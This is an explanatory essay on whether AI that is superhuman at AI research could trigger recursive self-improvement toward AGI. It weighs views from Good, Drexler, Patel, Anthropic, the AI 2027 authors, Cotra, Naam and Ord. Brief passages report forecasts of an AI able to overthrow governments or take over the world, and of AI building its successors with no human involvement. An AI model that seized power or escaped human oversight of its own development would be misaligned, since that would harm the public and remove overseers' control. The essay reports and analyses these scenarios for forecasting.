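# Emergent Abilities, Narrow Superhuman AI and the Acceleration of AGI Research

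## The hypothesis and its four links

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, the full range of intellectual work that people do. There is no agreed way to build it, but one proposed route starts with a system that beats the best human experts in a single field. If that field is AI research, or one that AI research depends on, the system could help make better AI systems, which could eventually be general. AI research here means all the work of making better AI, including engineering, data, experiments and choosing what to try.

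Stated in full, the hypothesis has four links:

1. As developers make models larger, the models gain an ability that nobody specifically trained.
2. The ability becomes superhuman in one field.
3. That field is AI research, or a field that serves it, such as mathematics, programming or chip design.
4. The resulting research raises the general ability of AI systems.

The hypothesis as stated fails if any link fails. If all four hold, AI systems might build better AI systems that then do the same, a loop researchers call *recursive self-improvement*.

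### The basic concepts

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out random. In training, a program feeds the network text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to make the right word more likely. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, estimated that the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025 and that the figure was growing about fivefold a year.

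A *scaling law* is a regular relationship between how well a model performs and the compute, data and number of parameters used to build it. The best-known ones concern the loss, which falls so smoothly as models grow that developers can forecast it. They cannot tell from this forecast which tasks the model will be able to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three-digit addition as an often-cited example. Models did it badly until they reached a certain size, and then their scores jumped. In 2022 Wei and colleagues, most of them then at Google, used the term *emergent ability* for an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extending the trend in the smaller ones. Other researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are.

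Link one mostly requires that an ability was not trained for, and such an ability can still be predicted. Whether anyone predicted it affects how much warning people get, but hardly matters for links two to four.

*Reinforcement learning* is a different kind of training, which developers usually apply after a model has learned from text. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model towards attempts that score well. This suits a *checkable task*, one whose result a program can score quickly, reliably and with little computation. The result might be a formal proof or the running time of a piece of software. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits reinforcement learning on checkable answers with a number of the past year's gains, particularly in coding and mathematics.

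Researchers compare systems using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring. A *capability index* combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Both can make a system look more capable than it is, because test questions sometimes leak into the training data. Bengio and colleagues also warn that benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in real work.

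"Narrow" and "general" are the most easily misunderstood of these terms. Bengio and colleagues define *narrow AI* as a system designed for one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess. *General-purpose AI*, which includes today's large language models, can perform a variety of tasks but may still fall well short of general intelligence. *Narrow superhuman performance*, the subject of link two, means doing better than the best human experts in one field, so matching the average expert or passing a professional exam is not enough. The term applies regardless of how the system was designed or what it can do in other fields. For example, a general-purpose model that outperformed every mathematician at mathematics would qualify even if it could not plan a week's work.

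### Good's order and its reversal

The idea that AI might build better AI is much older than language models. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

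Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), had described the steps. The main problem, in Good's view, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to the equivalent of a human baby would be a matter of expense, and a "baby Newton" would cost only slightly more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good's guess for the date was 1978. Good also allowed that machines might stop improving before they became very intelligent, and be useful only for retrieving information and translating languages. In that case, Good looked to specially bred human geniuses to bring about the intelligence explosion.

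The present hypothesis reverses Good's order and starts with a narrow system. In Good's argument, a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity must, by definition, beat them at designing machines. But a system could be the best AI researcher in the world without having general intelligence or being able to build anything that has it. Whether its research would lead to general intelligence is an empirical question, and the hypothesis relies on link four alone to answer it. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) keeps Good's order, listing recursive self-improvement as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, so general intelligence already exists when the loop begins.

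The closer precedent is a model that K. Eric Drexler published at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler accepts that AI could come to improve AI very quickly, but he replaces the single self-improving machine with *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job for a client. Some of these systems develop new services. He describes AI research as a set of loosely coupled tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, searching for better network designs and laying out chips, none of which "requires universal competence". In his model, general intelligence is the whole collection's open-ended capacity to add services, so no single system has to be general.

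Drexler argues that AI research can be fully automated because advances in AI will allow people to automate all human tasks, bit by bit, and the parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks. The logic is valid, but it assumes that AI will master every human task, which is the breadth that the present hypothesis is meant to establish. The argument does show that anyone who expects AI to take over all other intellectual work needs a reason for leaving out AI research. Drexler was more cautious about the near term. Automated search already found good network designs in 2017, but people had to decide what to search through, and he expected new search spaces and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

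Drexler's services were mostly specialised products. The superhuman skills discussed here belong to large general-purpose models, which learn many abilities from one training process, and the end point that people hope for or fear is a system that is itself general.

### Where the chain could break

Link one fails if the abilities that matter turn out to be ones that developers trained on purpose. Reinforcement learning makes this a serious possibility, since a company that wants a model to program better can give it programming tasks and reward it for solving them. Links two to four could still hold, because they require a system that is superhuman at AI research, even if someone deliberately trained it to be. But there would no longer be grounds to expect that scaling produces this skill without deliberate training.

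An ability might also fall short of the best experts, or surpass them only on a benchmark, and either would break link two. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent (a system that plans and uses tools with little supervision) wrote working code, but people had to do significant work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A benchmark that checks only whether the code runs would have missed these problems. In parts of mathematics, such doubts about AI's ability no longer apply.

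Link three depends on what AI research consists of. Much of it is engineering that a program can check. Some of it is *research taste*, meaning judgement about which problems, experiments and results deserve attention, and nobody has a quick and reliable way to score that. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 that separates the two fairly well. The experimenters took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, and gave them to AI agents, which had to design an experiment, run it and evaluate the results without seeing the papers. Human researchers then graded the work. The agents could do the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning approaches that had plainly failed. If that weakness lasts, an AI that is superhuman at engineering will not be a superhuman AI researcher, but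 a test of one summer's models cannot settle whether it will last.

The fourth link fails, while the other three hold, if AI research speeds up but the resulting models are only faster, cheaper and better at the same things as before. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects more or less this. He agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering that keeps large numbers of AI chips working together. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature". An earlier Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, gives a reason to expect friction: AI may get much better at every narrow task in building a leading model, while each extra batch of agents and compute brings more loss and repetition. The relevant quantity is the *returns to research*, or how much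 AI software improves for each doubling of research effort. If returns are low, even a great deal of automated research will improve AI software only a little.

### Why likely links can make an unlikely chain

Take some invented numbers. Someone thinks about each link and gives it a probability of 0.7, so that every step seems more likely than not. If the links are independent, the probability that all four hold is

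0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24,

and this person should bet about three to one against the hypothesis while finding nothing in it implausible. A story with many steps is easy to believe one step at a time, and the multiplication is a useful corrective.

It can also mislead, because these links are surely not independent. One underlying fact might make several of them hold together: how far the skills that a model learns on some tasks carry over to others. Strong carry-over would produce untrained abilities, help with the parts of AI research that no program can score, and make it easier to turn research into general ability. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that carry-over is strong with probability 0.6, and that each link then holds with probability 0.95. With probability 0.4 it is weak, and each link holds with probability only 0.325. Taken alone, each link still has a probability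 of 0.7, since 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.70. But if the links are independent within each of the two cases, the probability of the whole chain is

0.6 × 0.95⁴ + 0.4 × 0.325⁴ ≈ 0.49,

which is double the earlier answer from the same four judgements. If the links always stood or fell together, it would be 0.7.

Correlation between the links can also lower their combined probability. As companies train harder for superhuman programming, link two becomes more likely, but it becomes less likely that the skill emerged without anyone training for it.

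One way of multiplying is correct whatever the correlations. It takes the probability of each link on the supposition that the earlier ones hold:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3).

It is difficult to suppose properly that the earlier links hold. Someone who estimates the probability of link four while picturing today's systems is answering the wrong question, because link four assumes that superhuman AI researchers already exist.

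Bengio and colleagues report a pilot survey that illustrates the difference. It asked forecasters whether, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Forecasters who specialise in AI gave a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. For scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects, their estimate rose to 18%. Assuming something like link three therefore more than doubled their probability of the acceleration that link four would need, but still left it below one in five. These forecasts date from before December 2025, and they are better evidence of how the links depend on each other than of what to expect now.

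Any such probability applies only to this route to general intelligence. More compute and data might also produce it, or people might have the necessary idea without AI's help.

### The direct and the indirect version

Link three contains two hypotheses, joined by "or". In the *direct version*, a system excels at AI research itself, including choosing what to try. In the *indirect version*, a system excels at mathematics, programming or chip design, and human AI researchers use what it produces.

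Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, holds a strong form of the direct version. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects this to lead to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current systems lack basic learning capabilities and that this limits their productivity, so he does not assume they are already general.

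The indirect version requires less of an AI, which could help with jobs that don't need the research taste of a top scientist. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement*, gives mundane examples. Training often succeeds despite mistakes throughout the software that runs it, so an AI that found and fixed those mistakes could speed training up. An AI could also write tools that show researchers more clearly what is happening in a training run.

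It also yields a smaller speedup. If writing code took half of a research team's time, and AI reduced that half to nothing, the team would work twice as fast. It could not go faster than that however superhuman the programming became, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before. The direct version removes this limit, but it requires AI to do well at work that is hard to score. Bengio and colleagues mention two of the obstacles: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model.

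In practice the indirect version may gradually become the direct one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* looks ahead to systems "capable of fully building their own successors", which is the direct version, but the history it gives is mostly about programming. Until 2023 the company's staff wrote their own code. They then began to copy short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited code, sometimes entire files. Each of these steps is evidence for the indirect version, but supports the direct one only if choosing what to build can be automated in the same way as building it.

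## The view that skill at AI research is enough

An AI that could choose what to build, as the direct version requires, might still be poor at most other work. Some people think this would not matter, because the systems such an AI builds will be general even if it never becomes general itself. Patel came to this view only in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He changed his mind largely because of how fast AI had improved at mathematics.

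### From mathematics to AI research

Patel's argument has four steps:

1. Today's AI is narrow, and worse than people at most kinds of work.
2. It excels where a program can check the results.
3. AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI does best.
4. Progress in AI research therefore becomes progress in AI generally, even if a narrow system makes it.

Patel uses "narrow" loosely. GPT-6, OpenAI's current generation of models, will attempt almost any task, but Patel calls it narrow because it can solve a famous open problem in mathematics yet cannot edit his videos. One reader made the common complaint that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress described in the essay. Patel more or less agrees about everyday work, but his argument depends only on AI being excellent at AI research.

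The second step relies on reinforcement learning. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher at Anthropic, told Patel (2025) that it could bring a language model to expert level, given the right feedback, but that this had been shown conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming. The mathematical results have since become far stronger. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to an estimate in Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), one person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to get through as much.

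The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Patel reaches by considering an objection. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that AI was starting to automate proof, but that there was very little evidence it could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this, but points out that AI solved a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes without that ability, and argues that the lack of it will matter even less in AI research.

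His reason is that mathematicians and AI companies value different things. Mathematicians care about proofs partly for the understanding they bring, so inventing group theory was worth far more than settling one more conjecture about dots in the plane. An AI company wants a recipe that trains models more cheaply or makes them smarter, and can use it without knowing why it works. According to Patel, deep learning has needed little new theory in the past fifteen years. Working through thousands of unremarkable ideas would be of limited use in mathematics but could be enormously valuable in AI research.

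The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking results. A proof checker gives a definite answer that stays true, whereas an experiment on a small model gives a noisy number that may not hold for a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. With Davidson's invented numbers, the design makes a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient, so an AI that screened ideas on small models might reject it. Davidson agrees that such methods count against a self-sustaining acceleration, but he thinks the effect is small, given how he guesses companies measure their progress.

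### The transformer, two years early

Patel's main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, which researchers published in 2017. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. This made them slow to train and likely to lose information from early in a long passage. A transformer uses *attention*, which lets it draw on every word in a passage at once and give more weight to the relevant ones.

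Patel retells part of a half-finished essay by Douglas on how researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier. In his retelling, many researchers had seen well before 2017 that attention could help a network train in parallel and pass information across long sequences. If so, the field already had the central idea and lacked someone to develop it far enough. Patel thinks AI is well suited to such discoveries because it is extremely persistent and knows the literature of many neighbouring fields. Translation also had standard benchmarks, so a program could have scored every attempt.

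The example relies on hindsight. Attention is easy to pick out from the ideas of 2015 now that we know it succeeded, but researchers at the time saw many other promising ideas. Patel's argument depends on how many combinations an AI would have had to try and how much compute that would have taken. Patel suggests measuring general ability by how fast an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The same test with machine-learning papers from before 2015 would show whether an AI could have found the transformer.

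Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, gives an example against this view. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), 张 reports that O'Neill distinguishes research with a clear, measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance. DeepMind had hoped to reach intelligence through games. Alec Radford, then at OpenAI, instead trained a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which led to GPT. O'Neill credits human intuition for this choice, and does not think any amount of optimisation of the games approach would have produced GPT. Patel's argument applies much better to discoveries like the transformer, which improved on scores people already used, than to discoveries like Radford's, which changed the score they cared about.

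### How narrow progress would become general

The last step rests on the claim that learning methods developed for one task turn out to work on many. Researchers built the transformer to beat the best translation systems, and it then proved very good at predicting ordinary text and generating images. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have a similar history. Their developers first debugged them on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them in many other fields. Patel explains both cases by saying that intelligence is general, so a real improvement in it shows up on many measures.

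An AI skilled only at AI research could work towards general ability without having to judge it, by aiming to improve something checkable, such as a model's loss on text it had not seen in training. Patel also suggests counting the open mathematical problems a model can solve, or timing how long it takes to master an unfamiliar video game. Critics reply that most of the work is in defining a measure that a model cannot exploit.

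If models improve because experts in law or medicine write better training material, an AI that knows only machine learning will get stuck. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, looked into this with an experiment that used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000. They compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data accounted for more of the progress in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. But the datasets had improved mainly because people had found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially, and machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in law or medicine. The result supports Patel on pre-training but is weak evidence about the later stages, where a developer may need an experienced video editor to explain what a good edit looks like.

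Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he thinks the resulting systems would be general in the way people are. But by his own account, GPT-3 was narrow, and GPT-6 is better at almost everything but still narrow. Another six years' worth of progress would produce a general system only if the progress still needed is no greater than the progress made between those two models. Patel argues at length about how fast AI will improve but says much less about how much improvement generality requires.

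### If AI never learns what to work on

*When AI builds itself*, published by the Anthropic Institute in June 2026, makes an argument that does not depend on Patel being right about the transformer. Anthropic accepts that AI may never gain research taste, and says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce it. But ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is already good at this cycle. Anthropic concludes that even a conservative reading of its evidence implies "compounding acceleration". People would spend most of their time setting directions, which is now a single-digit percentage of the work, and each person would steer far more research.

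These premises do imply a large acceleration, but it is less clear why it would keep compounding. As in the indirect version, the work left to people sets a limit. If choosing directions takes 5% of a team's time, the team can never work more than 20 times as fast. To exceed that limit, people would have to decide faster, or each decision would have to yield more progress. Anthropic already faces a smaller version of this problem, since its staff now struggle to review code as fast as AI writes it.

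Anthropic also offers a bolder reading, in which taste is another skill that AI will eventually acquire, as it did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Of the three futures it describes, Anthropic thinks current evidence points to the one where AI does most of the development while people still set directions and judge results. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the piece, had gone further a month earlier in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), giving a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He said he had reached this conclusion reluctantly, from public information.

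### The ladder in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four others published in April 2025. In it, one company's AI becomes a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher and finally a superintelligence, all within 2027. The team has since given the stages more practical definitions:

- **Automated coder.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. It takes the place of the scenario's superhuman coder.
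- **Superhuman AI researcher.** At this point, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI.** This is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is roughly what Patel means by superintelligence.

Each stage is supposed to help bring about the next. An automated coder lets researchers build and run experiments faster, though people still choose the experiments and the supply of chips still limits how many they can run. Faster experiments help the company produce an AI that can also choose experiments well. Its research then leads to AI that is good at everything else.

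The definition of the superhuman AI researcher is less demanding than the term suggests. It compares a company staffed only by AI with one staffed only by people, and the AI could meet it through speed and numbers while choosing experiments no better than an ordinary researcher does. The step from such a researcher to general ability gets the least argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, states this step, link four of the hypothesis, in one sentence as a consequence of link three: once there is a superhuman AI researcher, people can use it to build better AIs, and so they quickly reach an AI that is better at everything.

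The team's forecasts have shortened quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected the harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The biggest influence on them was an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Even in the most aggressive version of the team's own model, the probability of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

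Several of their methods give dates in roughly the same period. Extending the recent growth in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending the growth in how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. When the team keeps only the runs of its full model that match METR's estimate of the current speedup, the median is February 2027. But these methods are not independent. They draw heavily on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report, so an error about one company would affect most of them.

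People who take the possibility seriously disagree about the odds. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and worries that others have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo gives odds above 50%, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil about 20%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

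### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling that METR estimated to infer how much AI is speeding up the researchers themselves.

Her calculation treats capability as the product of two things:

effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute.

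A *compute multiplier* is an improvement in method that gets more out of the same computation. Because training compute and these improvements multiply together, their growth rates add. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while training compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. If methods had supplied two-thirds of the original growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

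Better methods in turn require researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

Without extra compute, tripling the pace of progress in methods takes nine times the labour, so a range of 2 to 3 for methods becomes 4 to 9 for labour. Cotra then rounds up to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and the help from AI has to grow just to sustain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. A tenfold speedup here is as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passes, which is different from having nine extra colleagues.

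The acceleration compounds if better AI speeds up researchers further and they then produce still better AI sooner. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of this process implies superintelligence within a year. She cautions that this conclusion depends on the acceleration compounding, and that the tenfold figure is very uncertain and could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. The published report also omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the speedup.

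The result depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered twice as much as experiment compute, the range of 4 to 9 would become roughly 3 to 5. If it mattered half as much, the range would be 8 to 27. The staff reports cannot establish which weighting is right, because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, as Anthropic notes of an earlier survey of its own researchers.

Cotra's formula also shows that a large gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in the pace of progress. In the example where each factor contributed one unit, progress at four times the original rate would require methods to contribute seven units, and so 49 times the original labour. To double the pace a second time, AI would have to speed researchers up more than five times as much as it did for the first doubling, before counting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cotra's extrapolation assumes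 that AI's help will grow that fast. It may, but METR's estimate of the present pace does not establish that it will.

### Which premises are empirical and which are assumed

| Premise | Status |
| --- | --- |
| AI does best where a program can check the result | Empirical, with strong support in mathematics and programming |
| AI research consists mostly of such work | Empirical, and disputed |
| Most AI progress is incremental | Empirical, but Anthropic gives examples and no count |
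| Learning methods invented for one task work on many others | Empirical for the transformer and reasoning models, which are famous because they spread |
| Methods that a narrow AI invents will spread as widely | Assumed |
| AI's help will grow faster than ideas become harder to find | Assumed in Cotra's extrapolation |
| Faster progress of the present kind will reach general intelligence | Assumed |

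The last assumption is the hardest to replace with evidence, because a system's loss and mathematical results can improve for years while it remains narrow. Patel's video-game measure is a better test. People master unfamiliar games quickly and current AI does not, which Patel regards as one of the main differences between them. If automated research began to close that gap without anyone training models on those games, that would be direct evidence for link four.

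## The view that research speeds up but does not run away

Cotra's extrapolation works only if AI's help grows faster than ideas become harder to find. Some people who take AI seriously doubt that it will. They agree that AI already beats the best experts in some fields and helps AI researchers, and they expect it to become more useful. But they don't expect the gains to compound for long.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubles the pace of research, adding 100% of the original pace. The faster research produces better AI, which adds another 50%, and the generation after that adds 25%. The additions keep halving and never stop, but they sum to 200%, so research levels off at three times its original pace. That would be a huge change but not an intelligence explosion, which requires additions that do not shrink in this way.

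### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam is a futurist and science-fiction writer who predicted the rise of solar power and batteries well before most people. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) grants that narrow superintelligence is already here and that AI is helping to improve itself. He expects AI to progress much faster than nearly any other technology, but he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

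Naam thinks real research is messier and harder than benchmarks. Smith (2026), who published Naam's essay on his blog, writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Naam's evidence is OpenAI data in which AI can automate only short chunks of the research process.

Naam also thinks that large gains in what AI produces yield small gains in progress. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, has described how this could happen. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked him and two others for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Schulman answered that each new model catches up with people in some areas, and then its weaker areas hold the work back. A model can write far more code than a person without making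 anyone 100 times as productive, because its judgement is worse and it cannot check itself well enough. He has also noticed a cycle in which a new model amazes people, who call it AGI, then find it stupid a month or so later. There may be more of these cycles to come than people expect.

Lambert uses a similar idea to explain why top researchers at AI companies expect AI to be better than them at their jobs within a few years. They are watching engineering speed up enormously. He expects good ideas to become much more valuable than good execution as engineering becomes less of a bottleneck.

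Naam's other arguments concern cost. Suppose each step of progress takes twice as much compute and money as the one before. The tenth step from now would then cost about a thousand times as much as today's, and smarter AI does not by itself supply the chips. Ideas also become harder to find, so a company may need better AI just to keep its present pace. The usual example is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. By one leading estimate, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the doublings continued only because the industry kept adding people and money. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a related objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack adequate support.

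The best reply is that better AI software would increase the number of AI researchers, which better chips did not do for chip research. If a new method lets an AI run on half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. Whether research runs away then depends on whether software improves faster than the effort needed to improve it grows. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared these two rates, using the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for effort, and found that software had probably improved faster. If that remained true once AI did the research, diminishing returns would slow an explosion without preventing it.

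But extra copies are useful only if they can work in parallel. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working this way produce dramatic gains. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem are a counterexample, at least where a program can check the answer.

### Naam's response to METR

Another premise of Naam's September essay was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. He wrote it before METR's November 2026 report, which estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. He had acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could well be doing the same.

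In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published about two weeks after the report, Naam (2026) acknowledges METR's finding. He objects that Anthropic forced METR to redact the most compelling evidence, and calls this irresponsible. His own evidence is data that OpenAI and Google have released on how well AI does real work inside their companies.

Naam compares *time horizons*, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Extrapolating from a capability index, he estimates that the best models on 1 September should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9 minutes, so the estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. When he uses estimates for the same models that the companies' data describe, they are still 33 and 41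 times the companies' figures. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

These figures seriously weaken the case for using benchmark horizons as a guide to everyday research. They weaken METR's finding less, since a company could double its pace by giving AI thousands of short tasks. They also describe other companies, and Naam lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. He also lists the objection that some of the tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no AI could reach an 80% threshold, however good it was.

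A more economic version of the argument holds up better against METR's finding. According to Smith, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

### Ord's reasons for expecting a slower path

Toby Ord, who works at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

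Ord thinks a lot depends on what kind of work remains. It may be enough to make small changes to present designs and keep whatever works, which he calls hill climbing. Current models may be able to do that, and growth could then be explosive. But the field may instead need rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence from networks of simple units (connectionism). AI has not yet shown that it can produce such ideas, and Ord has similar doubts about it in mathematics. He also thinks the models are less capable than they appear. He expects them to make at least one blatant error per hour of conversation, plus others that only a specialist would catch.

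The best reply is Anthropic's argument that AI can do the incremental work between great ideas. It is only partial, because it doesn't establish how many more great ideas general intelligence requires.

Ord's paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a mathematical consideration. Many models of self-improvement treat it as continuous. Let *A* stand for an AI's capability, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

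d*A*/d*t* = *A*².

Capability then becomes infinite at *t* = 1. In reality, though, somebody has to finish one improvement before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the *generation time*. If every generation takes one unit of time, the same rule becomes

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *A*ₙ²,

and capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. It grows absurdly fast but is never infinite. To become infinite, it would need infinitely many generations in a finite time. That could happen if the first generation took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, because those times add up to four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, since some steps, such as training a new model, will always take a while.

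Despite this result, growth in Ord's discrete models can still be much faster than exponential, and he says he isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. With a generation time of six months, the sequence above would multiply capability by 1,806 in two years, which most people would call an explosion. His view that an explosion is unlikely therefore has to depend mainly on the need for rare ideas.

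Ord also argues that a superintelligence might not be ready for most jobs. He compares it to the brightest graduate in the world, who would still need to learn a company's culture and earn people's trust before running it. He guesses that reaching senior-level performance could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten this by pooling their experience, but they could not experience events that have not happened yet. The argument is a good reason to expect a delay before AI transforms the economy, but a much weaker reason to expect one before AGI, because a system that can learn any job already has general intelligence as defined here. A lack of job experience also need not slow AI research, which happens largely inside the data centre.

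Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. He means AI that is capable of taking over the world and that at least doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. But he says "we don't know" is a better summary than any single year. He cannot rule out Kokotajlo's nine months, or even that it has already happened in secret, though he thinks both unlikely. He isn't reassured by the prospect of a mere speedup either, because it could leave safety research and public institutions further behind, and bigger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the problems of weaker ones. Ord gave the interview before the Navier–Stokes result and METR's report, so his median may have changed since.

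### What separates Erdil from Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed their forecasts with Patel in late November 2026, after both had had time to consider METR's report. Erdil still put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

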